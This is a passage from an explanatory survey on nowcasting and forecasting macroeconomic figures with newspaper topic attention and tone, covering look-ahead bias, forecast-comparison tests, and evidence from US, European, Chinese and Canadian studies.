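The rest of their design avoids using future data, since they use past vintages and re-estimate the regression on the preceding 60 quarters. The size of the remaining bias is unknown. It could be largest in 2008 and 2009, when much of the crisis vocabulary was new and when their added financial and news series helped most. Repeating the nowcasts with topics frozen at the end of 2001 would show how much of the gain depends on hindsight.

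### Smaller leaks

Several choices made before the regression can also use future information. Bybee and colleagues used the whole archive to choose the number of topics, the vocabulary and the newspaper sections, although nobody in 1990 knew which sections would last. These choices depend only on text and probably do little harm, but they can produce predictors that were unavailable at the time, such as the topic "Bush/Obama/Trump". A model with 50 topics groups all presidential administrations together, while one with 300 separates them.

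Detrending is more dangerous. In the earlier example of the terrorism series, the false decline before the jump appears only because the trend line is fitted to the full sample, which includes the later attack. Estimating means, standard deviations and persistence coefficients on the full sample causes milder versions of the problem. Each forecast should use values calculated only from data up to its date.

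A researcher can also use hindsight to choose a topic. Bybee and colleagues used data from the whole period to select "recession" for their main model. They also report an "out-of-sample" check, in which they select five topics and estimate their coefficients on the first half of the data, then apply them to the next year. They repeat this each year with a longer estimation window. In this check, the share of variation that the topics explain falls from 59% to 48% for employment growth, and from 21% to 6% for industrial production growth. These regressions match news with the same month's outcome, so they are not forecasts. The check also keeps the topics estimated on the full sample, so the declines reflect only the removal of hindsight from topic selection and the coefficients.

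Revised statistics can bias a comparison in either direction. If the conventional model receives figures that statisticians corrected years later, it has better data than any forecaster had at the time, and news looks less useful than it was. The measured error also depends on which release the forecast is compared with. A nowcast of 1.7% for US growth in the first quarter of 2026 would have missed the first release by 0.3 points and the figure published by the end of September by 0.8. Babii and colleagues use the first release, which makes sense for a nowcast, but a model that predicts it well may be worse at predicting the final figure.

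### A month's head start

Even a test without look-ahead bias can favor news because it is more recent than the other data. To nowcast first-quarter GDP at the end of February, Babii and colleagues use macroeconomic data for months up to January but news up to the end of February. This is realistic, but if adding news improves the nowcast, other data from February might have improved it as much.

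Share prices and credit spreads are the fairer rivals, because they also exist for the current month. Suppose four models have these errors (the numbers are invented):

| Predictors | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Last month's statistics | 1.00 |
| Statistics and this month's news | 0.92 |
| Statistics and this month's financial prices | 0.93 |
| Statistics, news and financial prices | 0.91 |

Adding news reduces the error by 8% when the model otherwise has only last month's statistics, but by only 2% when it already has current prices. A further check is to delay the news by a month. If the news still helps, it must contain information that statistics for the same month lack. Babii and colleagues add eight financial series and 76 news series in one step, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two groups.

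The financial data that a news index is compared with must also be up to date. An average of daily share prices over February is about two weeks old by the end of the month. Baker and colleagues used monthly averages in their model of policy uncertainty. Bybee and colleagues used month-end prices instead, partly because averaging had raised the correlation between successive monthly changes from 6% to 26%. The change made little difference to their results.

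Monthly data do not show whether the newspaper or the stock market reacted first. Bybee and colleagues use a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each variable from past values of all the variables. To estimate the effect of a surprise in one variable, they must order the variables, and the method attributes movements shared within a month to the variable placed earlier. A rise in recession attention from its 5th to its 95th percentile lowers industrial production by up to 1.99% when attention is placed first, but by 1.25% when it is placed last. Placing it directly after share prices gives about the same result as placing it last, so more than a third of the larger estimate comes from movements that attention shares with the stock market.

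### Is the difference in errors more than luck?

The usual test is the one Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each period, subtract the news model's squared error from the benchmark's:

d_t = e²_{benchmark,t} − e²_{news,t}

DM = (average of d_t) / (standard error of that average)

In large samples, a DM value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In the first section's four-quarter example, the differences d_t are 0, −3, 3 and 3, with an average of 0.75 and a standard error of 1.44, so DM is 0.52. The news model's RMSE is 16% lower, but four quarters provide almost no evidence that the model is really better. The same pattern would have to repeat for eleven years for the difference to be significant. If d_t is correlated over time, the standard error must account for that correlation.

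One month before the quarter's end, the nowcast by Babii and colleagues has an RMSE 17% below that of the New York Fed's nowcast, with a DM statistic of 1.43 in absolute value. They call this a significant increase in accuracy, but it is significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. A joint test over their three horizons gives stronger evidence, with a p-value of 0.042. Both tests compare nowcasts that differ in method as well as data. Measuring the incremental value of news requires testing the same model with and without it, and their tables of nowcast results do not include that test.

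In that comparison, the smaller model is a special case of the larger one. If news is useless, the larger model still estimates coefficients whose true values are zero, which adds noise to its forecasts. An ordinary DM test therefore tends to miss real but modest gains. Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed adding the squared gap between the two forecasts to d_t, which gives 2e_1(e_1 − e_2), where e_1 is the benchmark's error and e_2 the news model's. This corrected difference is used to test whether news has predictive content, while the uncorrected difference measures whether the larger model would have lowered a forecaster's errors.

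An encompassing test asks whether the benchmark forecast already contains everything useful in the news forecast. It estimates the weight w in

e_1 = w·(e_1 − e_2) + error

A weight of zero means the best combination excludes the news forecast. The weight can be positive even if the news model is less accurate. Suppose the benchmark's RMSE is 1 and the news model's is 1.2, neither is biased, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on news is then 0.32, and the combination has an RMSE of 0.93. The benchmark would do better in a DM test, although adding news to it would reduce the RMSE by 7%.

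Cross-validation sets the strength of a penalty within the estimation data, before the test forecast. If the researcher assigns 60 quarters to five groups at random, nearly every omitted quarter has a neighbour in the remaining data. Because attention and growth are persistent, the neighbour partly reveals the omitted quarter, and the chosen penalty may be too weak. Babii and colleagues use blocked cross-validation, in which each group is an unbroken run of quarters (twelve in this example). Only the quarters at the ends of a block have neighbours outside it. Lags reach across the boundaries, so leaving a gap of a few quarters on each side would be safer. Some blocks precede the data used to predict them, but this causes no look-ahead bias as long as all 60 quarters precede the test forecast.

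### One crisis and 180 topics

The 62 quarters in the GDP test contain one complete recession, and the whole *Journal* archive contains three. Suppose that in a test of 60 quarters, the news model's squared error is 4 lower than the benchmark's in each of six consecutive crisis quarters and equal to it in all others. If the test treats the quarters as independent, DM is 2.56, which looks convincing. If it instead treats each block of six quarters as one observation, and the crisis fills one of the ten blocks, the statistic is 1. It would stay at 1 however large the gain in the crisis, because a single event cannot show what will happen in the next one. In a plot of the running total of d_t, a gain from one episode appears as a single step.

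When many topics are tested, some are likely to look predictive by chance. If none of 180 topics had any predictive value, about nine would still pass a test at the 5% level. To keep the chance of even one false discovery near 5%, a simple correction counts a topic as predictive only if its p-value is below 0.0003, which corresponds to a test statistic of about 3.6.

In the 2020 draft, Bybee and colleagues used a LASSO to choose among the 180 topics and all their pairwise products, more than 16,000 candidates. For employment growth, the largest coefficient went to the product of "investment banks" and "Bush/Obama/Trump". Its p-value, adjusted for this selection, was 0.94, so there was almost no evidence for it. Such corrections account only for the search that a researcher reports, not for other outcomes, horizons or numbers of topics that she tried and left out.

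### Noise in the topic shares

News attention is an estimate, but most forecasting regressions treat it as exact. This is often harmless for forecasting, because the noise shrinks the regression coefficient to the right size for new data that are equally noisy.

A coefficient estimated on noisy attention figures is no longer right if the amount of noise changes. The *Journal* archive has an average of 1,900 articles a month. If all articles are the same length and a topic fills 30% of the text in 2% of them, its average attention is 0.6%. If chance determines which articles appear, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points for a monthly figure and 0.44 for a daily one. If the newspaper halves its number of articles, the variance of this noise doubles, and a coefficient from earlier years becomes too large. A full-sample topic model also understates the noise, because it estimates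 the early years' topics from far more text than a forecaster had then.

Noise also puts news at a disadvantage against cleaner data. Suppose recession attention and credit spreads measure the same hidden risk with independent errors, and the error variance is 1 for attention and 0.25 for spreads. The best forecast gives spreads four times as much weight as attention. In a short sample, a test may then find that news adds no predictive value, even though better estimates of attention would have improved the forecast. A negative result for one attention series therefore doesn't show that newspapers contain no useful information.

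Claims about a single topic need wider margins of error than studies usually report. Bybee and colleagues widen their confidence bands to account for having selected the "recession" topic, with little effect, but they still treat the attention series as free of estimation error. To include that error, they would have to draw a new sample of articles, refit the topics, rebuild the series and rerun the regression many times. Repeating the estimation from a few random starts would take less computation and would at least show whether the result depends on one run.

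### A checklist for reading a study

- Which articles did the researchers use to estimate the topics behind each forecast? (For a large language model, ask when its training text ends.)
- Did they also choose the vocabulary, number of topics, detrending and favoured topics without later data?
- Did they use past vintages, and which release of the outcome did they try to predict?
- Does the benchmark include financial prices as recent as the news?
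- Do they test the same model with and without news, using a method suited to nested models?
- How many separate recessions does the test period contain, and does the gain survive without the largest?
- How many topics, outcomes and horizons did they try?
- Does the result hold when they estimate the topics again from another random start?

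## How much do attention series add to forecasts of output, consumption and employment?

Forecasts from news attention have been more accurate than forecasts from FRED-MD for US consumption, less accurate for business investment, and about as accurate for GDP. These results compare the two data sets, and it is harder to establish how much news adds to conventional data. One study ran the same euro area GDP nowcasts with and without news, and adding news lowered the RMSE by 1% to 5%. For employment, the main evidence is a vector autoregression that shows what tends to follow heavy recession coverage, but not how much news would reduce forecast errors.

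### Matching the same month's figures

When Bybee and colleagues match five *Journal* topics with growth in the same month, the out-of-sample R² is 0.06 for industrial production and 0.48 for employment, where

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Taking the square root of 1 − R² converts these figures to relative RMSEs. Compared with predicting average growth every month, the topics have a relative RMSE of about 0.97 for industrial production and 0.72 for employment.

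A same-month fit could still be useful, because November's news is complete on 30 November and the November employment report comes out some days later. But average growth is an even weaker benchmark than an AR(1). Employment growth changes slowly, so last month's figure is a good guess for this month's. If the correlation between one month and the next were 0.7, last month's figure alone would reach an R² of 0.49, as high as that of the five topics. Industrial production growth is more erratic, and the topics explain almost none of it outside the estimation sample.

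The selected topics are another reason for caution. For employment, they include "Iraq" and "Bush/Obama/Trump" with negative coefficients and "Clintons" with a positive one. Bybee and colleagues remark that the regression contrasts employment under different presidents. Employment did grow quickly in the 1990s, but a topic that only identifies that decade does not help predict employment in the next.

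The same part of the study also compares news with FRED-MD, but only for stock returns. Five news topics explain 25% of the variation in monthly returns, while five series selected by the LASSO from 101 in FRED-MD, excluding interest rates and exchange rates, explain 9%. When the LASSO selects from both sets together, it keeps four topics and one FRED-MD series, the output of non-durable consumer goods, whose coefficient is insignificant and has an implausible sign. Newspapers therefore track the stock market much more closely than official statistics do, but this is of little help in forecasting GDP because forecasters can use share prices directly.

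### What follows heavy recession coverage

The vector autoregression (VAR) uses monthly data from 1985 to 2017 on five variables: news attention to recession, the S&P 500 share index, the federal funds rate, employment and industrial production. It predicts each variable from the previous three months of all five. A coefficient on past recession coverage therefore measures what that coverage adds to a prediction based on past output, employment, interest rates and share prices.

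The table shows the largest fall in output and employment after recession attention jumps from its 5th to its 95th percentile. It includes the same calculation for the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, from a VAR where that index replaces recession attention.

| | Recession attention, ordered first | Recession attention, ordered last | Policy uncertainty, ordered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.99% | −1.25% | −0.98% |
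| Employment | −0.92% | −0.51% | −0.34% |

In the first column, output reaches its low after 17 months and employment after 20. US payrolls were about 146 million in 2017, so a 0.92% fall in employment is roughly 1.3 million jobs, and a 0.51% fall is roughly 750,000. Putting attention last reduces the output response by 37% and the employment response by 45%, but both remain statistically significant.

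The result also holds when Bybee and colleagues control for other indicators. Policy uncertainty changes almost nothing. Including the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index, which is based on a household survey, reduces the largest output response from 1.99% to 1.74% and the employment response from 0.92% to 0.76%. Recession attention is also more strongly related to later output than share prices are, whichever of the two is ordered first.

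These responses look large partly because they follow a large jump in attention, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If attention were normally distributed, that jump would be 3.3 standard deviations, and a rise of one standard deviation would lower output by 0.6% with attention ordered first, or 0.4% with it ordered last.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to forecast accuracy. Suppose a predictor has a standardised coefficient of 0.2 in a regression on 400 months of data, and the other predictors are unrelated to it and explain nothing. Its t-statistic is about 4, which is strong evidence that the effect exists. Yet it explains 4% of the variance and lowers the RMSE by only 2%.

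Selecting "recession" from 180 topics comes closer to a test of accuracy, because cross-validation chooses the model with the lowest estimated forecast error. Adding that one topic improved the predictions, but the data did not support adding a second. Of the three competing indicators, policy uncertainty is among the last ten predictors to drop out as the penalty rises, while consumer sentiment and the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, drop out earlier.

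This result suggests that the other 179 topics are unnecessary, at least for forecasting these variables one month ahead. The topic model itself may also be unnecessary, because a monthly count of articles containing the word "recession" might work as well. The VAR comparisons do not include such a count.

The larger limitation is that the conventional model has only four series. FRED-MD has more than 100, including new claims for unemployment benefits, housing permits and many interest rates. Some of these also tend to turn before output does. Recession coverage may contain much of the same information, in which case it would add less to a model that included them. The topics also come from the whole archive, so earlier values of the attention series depend partly on later articles.

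The paper's central claim changed between the working paper and the journal. In the 2021 abstract, Bybee and colleagues wrote that news attention "explains 25% of aggregate stock market returns" and has a large incremental role in "modeling" macroeconomic dynamics. In the *Journal of Finance* abstract, they write that news attention "can forecast" stock market returns, and they replace "modeling" with "forecasting". They now use the articles that the method retrieves to explain improvements in forecasts rather than business cycles. The new claim is stronger, and the abstract omits the 25% figure, which measured a same-month relation.

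### Nowcasting US GDP with 118 series

Babii and colleagues measure the errors of nowcasts based on 34 macroeconomic series, including opinion surveys, and then add 8 financial series and 76 news series. They compare each nowcast with the first official figure over the 62 quarters from early 2002 to mid-2017. The AR(1) benchmark has an RMSE of 2.06 percentage points. The table gives RMSEs relative to that benchmark and includes two outside forecasts for comparison.

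| Made | Macro series only | Macro, financial and news | New York Fed | Median professional forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before the quarter's end | 0.739 | 0.779 | 0.946 | |
| One month before | 0.725 | 0.672 | 0.805 | 0.639 |
| At the quarter's end | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.707 | |

Adding the 84 extra series raises the RMSE by 5% two months before the end of the quarter, but lowers it by 7% one month before and by less than 1% at the end. Averaged over the three dates, the relative RMSE falls from 0.722 to 0.716. Babii and colleagues do not test whether these differences are significant.

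The model's advantage over the New York Fed comes mostly from its method. One month before the quarter's end, the expanded model's relative RMSE is 0.133 below the Fed's, and the version with only macroeconomic series is already 0.080 below. Two months before, both versions beat the Fed by a wide margin, and the macro-only version does so by more. The choice of estimator also matters more than the choice of data. With the same 118 series, the other penalised regressions and the principal components have relative RMSEs between 0.91 and 1.04, all worse than the macro-only model at every date.

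Over the 62 quarters, the added series reduce the sum of squared errors, calculated from the RMSEs, by about 19 squared percentage points at the one-month date and raise it by about 16 at the two-month date. A single quarter could account for the whole reduction. If the smaller model missed that quarter by 6 points and the larger model by 4, the sum would fall by 6² − 4² = 20.

The gain came largely from the financial crisis. Babii and colleagues plot the cumulative difference in squared errors with and without the additions, and the largest gains appear in that period. The plot averages only the one-month and end-of-quarter nowcasts, so it omits the date at which the additions made nowcasts worse.

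Repeating the tests without the crisis barely changes the results. At the one-month date, the test statistic against the New York Fed falls from 1.43 to 1.34, and the joint p-value over the three dates rises from 0.042 to 0.056. These figures show that the model's advantage over the Fed does not depend on the crisis, but they are little evidence that news helps, because the model would have much of that advantage with macroeconomic data alone.

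The gain during the crisis may come entirely from the eight financial series, which entered the model together with the news. Share prices and credit markets moved sharply in 2008. The model selects few series of either kind, but a series selected only in a crisis can still prevent a very large error, so the small number selected does not show which kind produced the gain.

All these figures are from the December 2020 version, which Babii and colleagues had already revised in response to referees. The paper appeared in a journal in 2022. In later work, three of the coauthors cite it for its finding about methods, that machine learning beat dynamic factor models on exactly the same data.

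### The euro area, with and without news

The later paper, *Nowcasting and aggregation* (Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues, 2025), makes the missing comparison. It nowcasts GDP growth for the 19 countries that then made up the euro area, using 64 conventional series for the relevant economies and markets, including four daily financial series. The news data come from about 2.5 million articles published between 2005 and 2022 in *The Economist*, Reuters News and *The Wall Street Journal*.

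For every country and day, a rule-based program finds sentences that mention the country together with the economy, employment or inflation. For each subject, it produces a count of these sentences and a score for their tone. The count resembles news attention, but it is not a share, and the researchers chose the subjects and search terms themselves.

One of Babii and colleagues' nowcasts combines three models, and its RMSE is 20% to 30% below that of a model that uses only euro-area totals. They then remove only the news from the combination. The nowcasts with news are 1% to 5% better than those without it, which they call a marginal improvement. Both versions include the financial series, so those series cannot be the source of this 1% to 5% gain.

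One month before the quarter's end, the US model with macroeconomic data only has an RMSE of about 1.49 percentage points. A 5% reduction would lower it to 1.42, and a 1% reduction to 1.48. By comparison, BEA revised its estimate for the third quarter of 2026 by 0.9 points within a month.

The result applies to attention series only with some reservations. The tone scores may account for some or all of the gain. A topic model might find useful subjects beyond the three the researchers chose. English-language international media probably cover Estonia or Slovenia less thoroughly than local newspapers do, so the estimate is probably too low for a forecaster with access to the local press.

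### News against FRED-MD

Ellingsen and colleagues ran the most extensive test of unsigned topic shares. They estimated their 80 Dow Jones topics only on news up to 1995 and took the rival predictors from past vintages of FRED-MD. Because FRED-MD includes share prices and interest rates, the test compares news with financial data as well as official statistics.

"News media versus FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting" forecasts growth in GDP, consumption and business investment for the 97 quarters from early 1996 to early 2020. At the end of each of a quarter's three months, it forecasts growth for that quarter and the next two, which gives nine comparisons per outcome. Each comparison is between the best of three models using news data (a LASSO, a random forest and a regression on principal components) and the best of the same three using FRED-MD.

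The news models forecast consumption more accurately than the FRED-MD models in seven of nine comparisons, and most of those seven differences are significant at the 10% level. The FRED-MD models forecast investment more accurately in all nine. For GDP, the news models tend to have lower RMSE, but no difference is significant. The nine comparisons use the same quarters and similar data, so the seven results favoring news for consumption are much weaker evidence than seven independent results would be.

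Choosing the best model after seeing the results may also bias the comparison towards news. The news forecasts vary more across the three methods than the FRED-MD forecasts do, so picking the best of the three improves the news results more. The bias is probably modest, though, because the random forest was the best news model so often that a forecaster who had chosen it in advance would have lost little accuracy.

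The next table compares the errors of forecasts made at the end of a quarter's second month. Each figure is the RMSE of the best news model divided by the RMSE of either an autoregression or the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters.

| Outcome | Compared with | Current quarter | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Autoregression | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
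| | Professional forecasters | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Investment | Autoregression | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| | Professional forecasters | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| GDP | Autoregression | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | Professional forecasters | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.13 |

The news models contain no past values of the outcome, yet they forecast consumption about a tenth better than an autoregression does, and all three differences are significant at the 1% level. For GDP and investment, none of the differences from the autoregression in the table is significant. The best news model barely improved on the autoregression for GDP, so the finding that news forecasts GDP about as well as the 100 economic series in FRED-MD is less impressive than it sounds.

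Some of the news model's gains over a second benchmark, constant growth, are very large but deserve little weight. For current-quarter consumption, the model's relative RMSE is 0.85 at the end of the second month and 0.46 at the end of the third, but only the first difference is significant. The loss of significance as the ratio nearly halves suggests that the benchmark made one or two very large errors.

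Professional forecasters did better than the news models for every outcome and horizon. For consumption, the gap is mostly not statistically significant, and almost all of it in the current-quarter forecasts comes from the Great Recession. Similarly, in the US GDP nowcasts by Babii and colleagues, the median professional forecast has a lower RMSE than the model over the full period (0.639 against 0.672), but the model is slightly ahead when the crisis is excluded. Neither difference is significant. In 2008 and 2009, news seems to have improved on the official statistics, but professional forecasters, who could read both, did better still.

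Neither study combines the survey with a news model, so neither tests whether adding news would improve on the survey, which forecasters can download for free. A higher RMSE for news alone does not rule out such an improvement.

### How much weight does news deserve?

A forecaster in 2005 could not know which data set would turn out best by 2020. Ellingsen and colleagues therefore also combine their six forecasts, three from news and three from FRED-MD, using the weights that minimise the squared errors up to the date of each forecast. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. This test starts in 2002 because the first weights need 24 quarters of earlier forecasts.

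For predictions made in the first month of a quarter, the news models together have a weight above 70% for consumption and above 50% for GDP during most of the period. Even for investment, the one case where they did worse in every direct comparison, the news models contributed something, with a weight above 20% for the next two quarters.

A news forecast can get a large weight in a combination and still reduce the error only slightly. Suppose the conventional forecast has an RMSE of 1 and the news forecast 0.96, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, as errors often do when both models miss the same surprises. The best combination then gives news a weight of about 70% and has an RMSE of 0.95, only 5% lower than that of the conventional forecast alone. If the two RMSEs were equal and the correlation were the same, each forecast would get half the weight, and combining them would reduce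 the error by 2.5%.

Ellingsen and colleagues also put all the news and FRED-MD series into one model, which is the most direct way to measure what news adds. The conclusions are much the same as with the combined forecasts. News complements FRED-MD, particularly for consumption, but the most accurate models for investment still tend to use FRED-MD alone. Combining the separate forecasts works slightly better than merging the data.

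Their findings hold under several changes in the design. Estimating the models on a moving window of recent data makes the forecasts a little less accurate but leaves the ranking of the data sets unchanged. Judging the forecasts against the first or second official release instead of the final figures also leaves the ranking unchanged, although the news models do relatively better against the final figures. Babii and colleagues judge their nowcasts against the first release, which may be one reason their news series appear to add so little.

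The paper appeared in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2022. *News media versus FRED‐MD for macroeconomic forecasting (replication data)* (Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud, 2022) makes the data public and repeats the main conclusions of the working paper. The test period ends just as the pandemic begins, so it excludes the collapse in consumption in the second quarter of 2020.

### Early and late in the quarter

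If news is useful because it is early, it should help most when few statistics are available, and the Dow Jones results fit this expectation. The RMSE of the LASSO nowcast of consumption from FRED-MD falls by about 20% between the end of the quarter's first month and the end of its third, as figures for the quarter come out. The news nowcasts hardly improve over the same two months. News therefore compares best with FRED-MD early in the quarter, mainly because the FRED-MD nowcast is still poor then.

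News also does relatively better for future quarters than for the current one, and its advantage is greatest for consumption one quarter ahead. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that news is more forward-looking than the statistics. Their tests on monthly data give some support for this. The average news topic helps to predict almost 40% of the FRED-MD series, while no FRED-MD series helps to predict as many as 20% of the topics. These tests use revised figures and the full period, so they do not show that a forecaster could have used the relation at the time.

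In the US nowcasts by Babii and colleagues, by contrast, the added series make the forecasts less accurate at the earliest date, when they should be most useful. The difference in benchmarks may explain this. Their macroeconomic data include the opinion surveys that the New York Fed uses, which also arrive early and describe the current month. FRED-MD consists mainly of measured quantities and prices, so fewer of its series can substitute for news at the start of a quarter. Adding 84 predictors may also have made the model more prone to error. Repeating the test without the surveys would help to distinguish the two explanations.

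*Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* (Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson, 2026), a San Francisco Fed study, tests whether news contains anything that the statistics will not reveal a few weeks later. It forecasts the risk of a US recession from FRED-MD and from a small group of "soft" series that combines household surveys with measures of tone and uncertainty in texts. It then lets the conventional model use information that forecasters would not have had at the time, first by adding the figures published in the following month and then by using fully revised data.

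The conventional forecasts improve, but the soft series still add predictive power, so their value does not come only from being available earlier. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues pool surveys with text in this test, and none of their series is a topic share, so the test cannot show how much of the extra information comes from newspapers. Repeating the test with attention series would separate the two explanations for the consumption result.

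### China and Canada

The closest thing to a replication abroad is *Words or numbers?* by Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2024), which used LDA to estimate topics from 866,234 articles published over 20 years in Chinese economic newspapers. Like Ellingsen and colleagues, they linked the monthly series to their outcomes with MIDAS and compared three machine-learning methods. Nowcasts of GDP growth and inflation expectations based on news attention were about as accurate as those based on conventional data, or more accurate, and the random forest was again the most accurate method.

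News did best for inflation expectations. This fits the argument that newspapers describe what people believe about the economy, since inflation expectations are beliefs. It also resembles the American pattern, in which news predicts household spending better than business investment. But 20 years of data provide only 80 quarters for both estimation and testing, and news can match the accuracy of conventional data without improving forecasts that already use that data. A forecaster who has both kinds of data needs to know how accurate they are in combination.

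*Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (Ayivodji, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studies Canada using more than 50,000 newspaper articles about monetary policy from 1977 to 2024. It reports that media indicators built from these articles improve out-of-sample forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. The indicators measure the tone, uncertainty and time orientation of the coverage as well as its topics, so the finding only loosely supports using attention shares as predictors.

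The economic model of Ayivodji and colleagues divides the tone of coverage into four parts: a carry-over from earlier coverage, a response to output and inflation, a response to the central bank's announcements, and a remainder that they attribute to editors' choices. The amount of coverage could be divided the same way. A forecaster with up-to-date statistics and interest rates already knows most of what is in the first three parts. News about output and inflation is useful only until the official figures arrive, and the editors' part helps only if it affects what households and firms do or reflects something that no statistic records.

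No one appears to have repeated the *Journal*, Dow Jones or US nowcasting tests with data from after early 2020. The consumption result, the strongest evidence for attention series, therefore still depends on one news archive and a test period with two complete recessions.

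## Does it help to know whether the coverage is good or bad?

Tone adjustment gives an attention series a positive or negative sign, depending on whether the coverage is favourable. The clearest evidence that it helps comes from the Netherlands, where signed topics lowered the RMSE of GDP nowcasts by up to 12% compared with plain shares of the same topics, excluding four extreme quarters. Norwegian and German researchers have also forecast GDP well with signed topics, but their main tests do not separate the effect of the sign from those of the topics and the forecasting method.

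### Attention without a direction

Heavy housing coverage can accompany a building boom or a wave of foreclosures. Suppose growth responds to housing news as follows:

y = β·s·x + e

Suppose housing news contributes β·s·x to expected growth, where x is attention to housing, s is +1 when the coverage is favourable and −1 when it is unfavourable, and β is positive. A forecaster who has only x must estimate one coefficient for both kinds of coverage. If tone is unrelated to the amount of coverage, that coefficient will be about β·(2p − 1), where p is the share of periods with favourable coverage. When p is 60%, it is about 0.2β. If the housing market then crashes and nearly all the coverage turns bad, the correct coefficient is close to −β, and the model predicts faster growth just as the economy turns down. When p is 50%, the coefficient is about zero, so housing coverage looks useless even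 though it predicts growth for anyone who knows its tone.

Two topics from German newspapers show when the sign matters. Okuneva, Hauber and colleagues (2024) signed topics from a large news archive in *Nowcasting German GDP with Text Data*. The study is also the first chapter of the dissertation *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Market Analysis with Newspaper Articles* (Okuneva, 2025), which plots the plain and signed versions of each series. The topic "economic crises and recessions" already implies bad news, so its signed version is mostly the plain series turned upside down. But the topic on German carmakers has held steady at about 1% of the news since 2006, so its plain share barely changes during the financial crisis, while its signed version falls sharply.

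A built-in sign may also be one reason why Bybee and colleagues' selection from unsigned topics kept only "recession".

Some forecasting methods can partly infer whether coverage is good or bad news without any measure of tone. In a random forest, the effect of housing coverage can depend on how much recession coverage there is, which may have helped the method forecast with the Dow Jones topics, which don't measure tone. A model whose coefficients change over time can adjust when housing coverage becomes bad news, but only after making some errors.

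### From article tone to a signed series

Researchers estimate topic shares as before and then take three further steps:

1. Score the tone of each article.
2. Combine the scores with the topic shares to get a signed value for each topic and day.
3. Average or smooth the daily values, which are very noisy.

The simplest way to score an article's tone is with a list of positive and negative words. Van Dijk and de Winter (2024), in *Nowcasting GDP using tone-adjusted time-varying layered news topics*, add up the scores of an article's words and divide by its length. They translated a list that Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald developed for company reports, and added Dutch expressions to reach 1,672 words and phrases.

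Word lists produce predictable errors. "Increased" usually counts as positive, so a simple count would treat "unemployment increased" as good news. *Nowcasting GDP using tone-adjusted time varying news topics* (van Dijk and de Winter, 2023), an earlier version of the Dutch study, includes word combinations that reverse the sign in such cases. The right list also depends on the subject. In another chapter of the dissertation, Okuneva and two coauthors found that a standard economic word list gave implausible results for salmon farmers' share prices until they added the industry's vocabulary.

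The alternative is to train a classifier on articles that people have rated. For the German study, Okuneva and her coauthors used ratings from Media Tenor International, a research institute whose coders had judged what articles implied about the business cycle. They kept only sentences with words related to the economy or the business cycle, and trained a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes text word by word and retains information from earlier words. The network sorts articles into "negative" and "everything else". It was right on 67% of 256 articles it had not seen, compared with about 50% for guessing, and a word list did clearly worse than the network.

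An accuracy of 67% is low for a single article, but the study sets the sign for each topic and day by majority vote among the 11 articles with the highest share of that topic. If the classifier's errors were independent and all 11 articles had the same true tone, the vote would be right on about 88% of days. The real figure is probably lower, because articles about the same event use similar words, which lead the classifier to make the same errors.

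An invented newspaper runs four 500-word articles on each of two days. The fourth article never mentions housing, so the table leaves it out.

| | Housing share | Good day: positive / negative words | Good day: tone | Bad day: positive / negative words | Bad day: tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 60% | 15 / 5 | +0.02 | 5 / 20 | −0.03 |
| Article 2 | 30% | 8 / 3 | +0.01 | 4 / 9 | −0.01 |
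| Article 3 | 10% | 5 / 10 | −0.01 | 10 / 5 | +0.01 |

Attention to housing is 25% on both days, so the plain series does not move. There are two ways to sign it:

- **Majority vote, as in Germany:** Two of the three articles are positive on the good day and two are negative on the bad day. The signed values are +25% and −25%.
- **Multiplication, as in the Netherlands:** Each article's tone is multiplied by its housing share, and the results are added up. The good day gives 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.014. The bad day gives −0.020.

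Multiplication preserves the strength of the tone, so the bad day counts for more than the good one. The vote discards that strength, and a single article changing from positive to negative can move the series from +25% to −25%. But a few articles with extreme language cannot dominate a vote. The choice made little difference in Germany, where Okuneva and her coauthors obtained similar series when they used the average tone of the 11 articles or based the vote on only 7 or 9.

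Signing the index also loses information, because a value near zero can mean either that newspapers ignored housing or that they wrote a lot about it and disagreed. A forecaster who suspects that heavy but divided coverage matters should keep the unsigned series as well.

Each article's topic shares add up to one, so multiplying them by the article's tone divides that tone among the topics. Adding up the signed values of all topics therefore gives the total tone of the day's articles. In the Dutch data, a six-month average of this overall tone has a correlation of 0.79 with annual GDP growth.

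Unlike plain shares, signed topics can all fall together, as they did in the Netherlands at the start of the pandemic. This makes them better suited to a factor model, which captures common movements. The Norwegian, Dutch and German studies all use factor models, so part of the benefit they find may come from this match between data and method, and a random forest might gain less from signed topics.

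### Signed topics against expert forecasts

Thorsrud compared GDP nowcasts based on signed topics from *Dagens Næringsliv* with the Norwegian central bank's official nowcasts and with those from an advanced system that combines many forecasts. The news-based nowcasts were at times up to 15% better, though that figure reflects the best results, not the average. They did especially well around turning points in the business cycle. This is a more demanding comparison than one with an AR(1), because central bank staff have the conventional data and can also read the newspaper.

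Part of the gain comes from how the model treats the topics. A threshold determines when a topic's loading drops to zero:

λ_{i,d} = λ*_{i,d} if |λ*_{i,d}| is at least τ_i, and 0 otherwise

Here λ*_{i,d} is an underlying loading that changes gradually from day to day, and τ_i is the threshold for topic i. If the threshold is 0.10 and the loading falls from 0.15 to 0.12 to 0.08, the model uses 0.15, 0.12 and then 0. In the companion study that built the daily business-cycle index, Thorsrud found that both the newspaper data and this threshold improved it. The 15% therefore reflects the topics, their signs and the model together.

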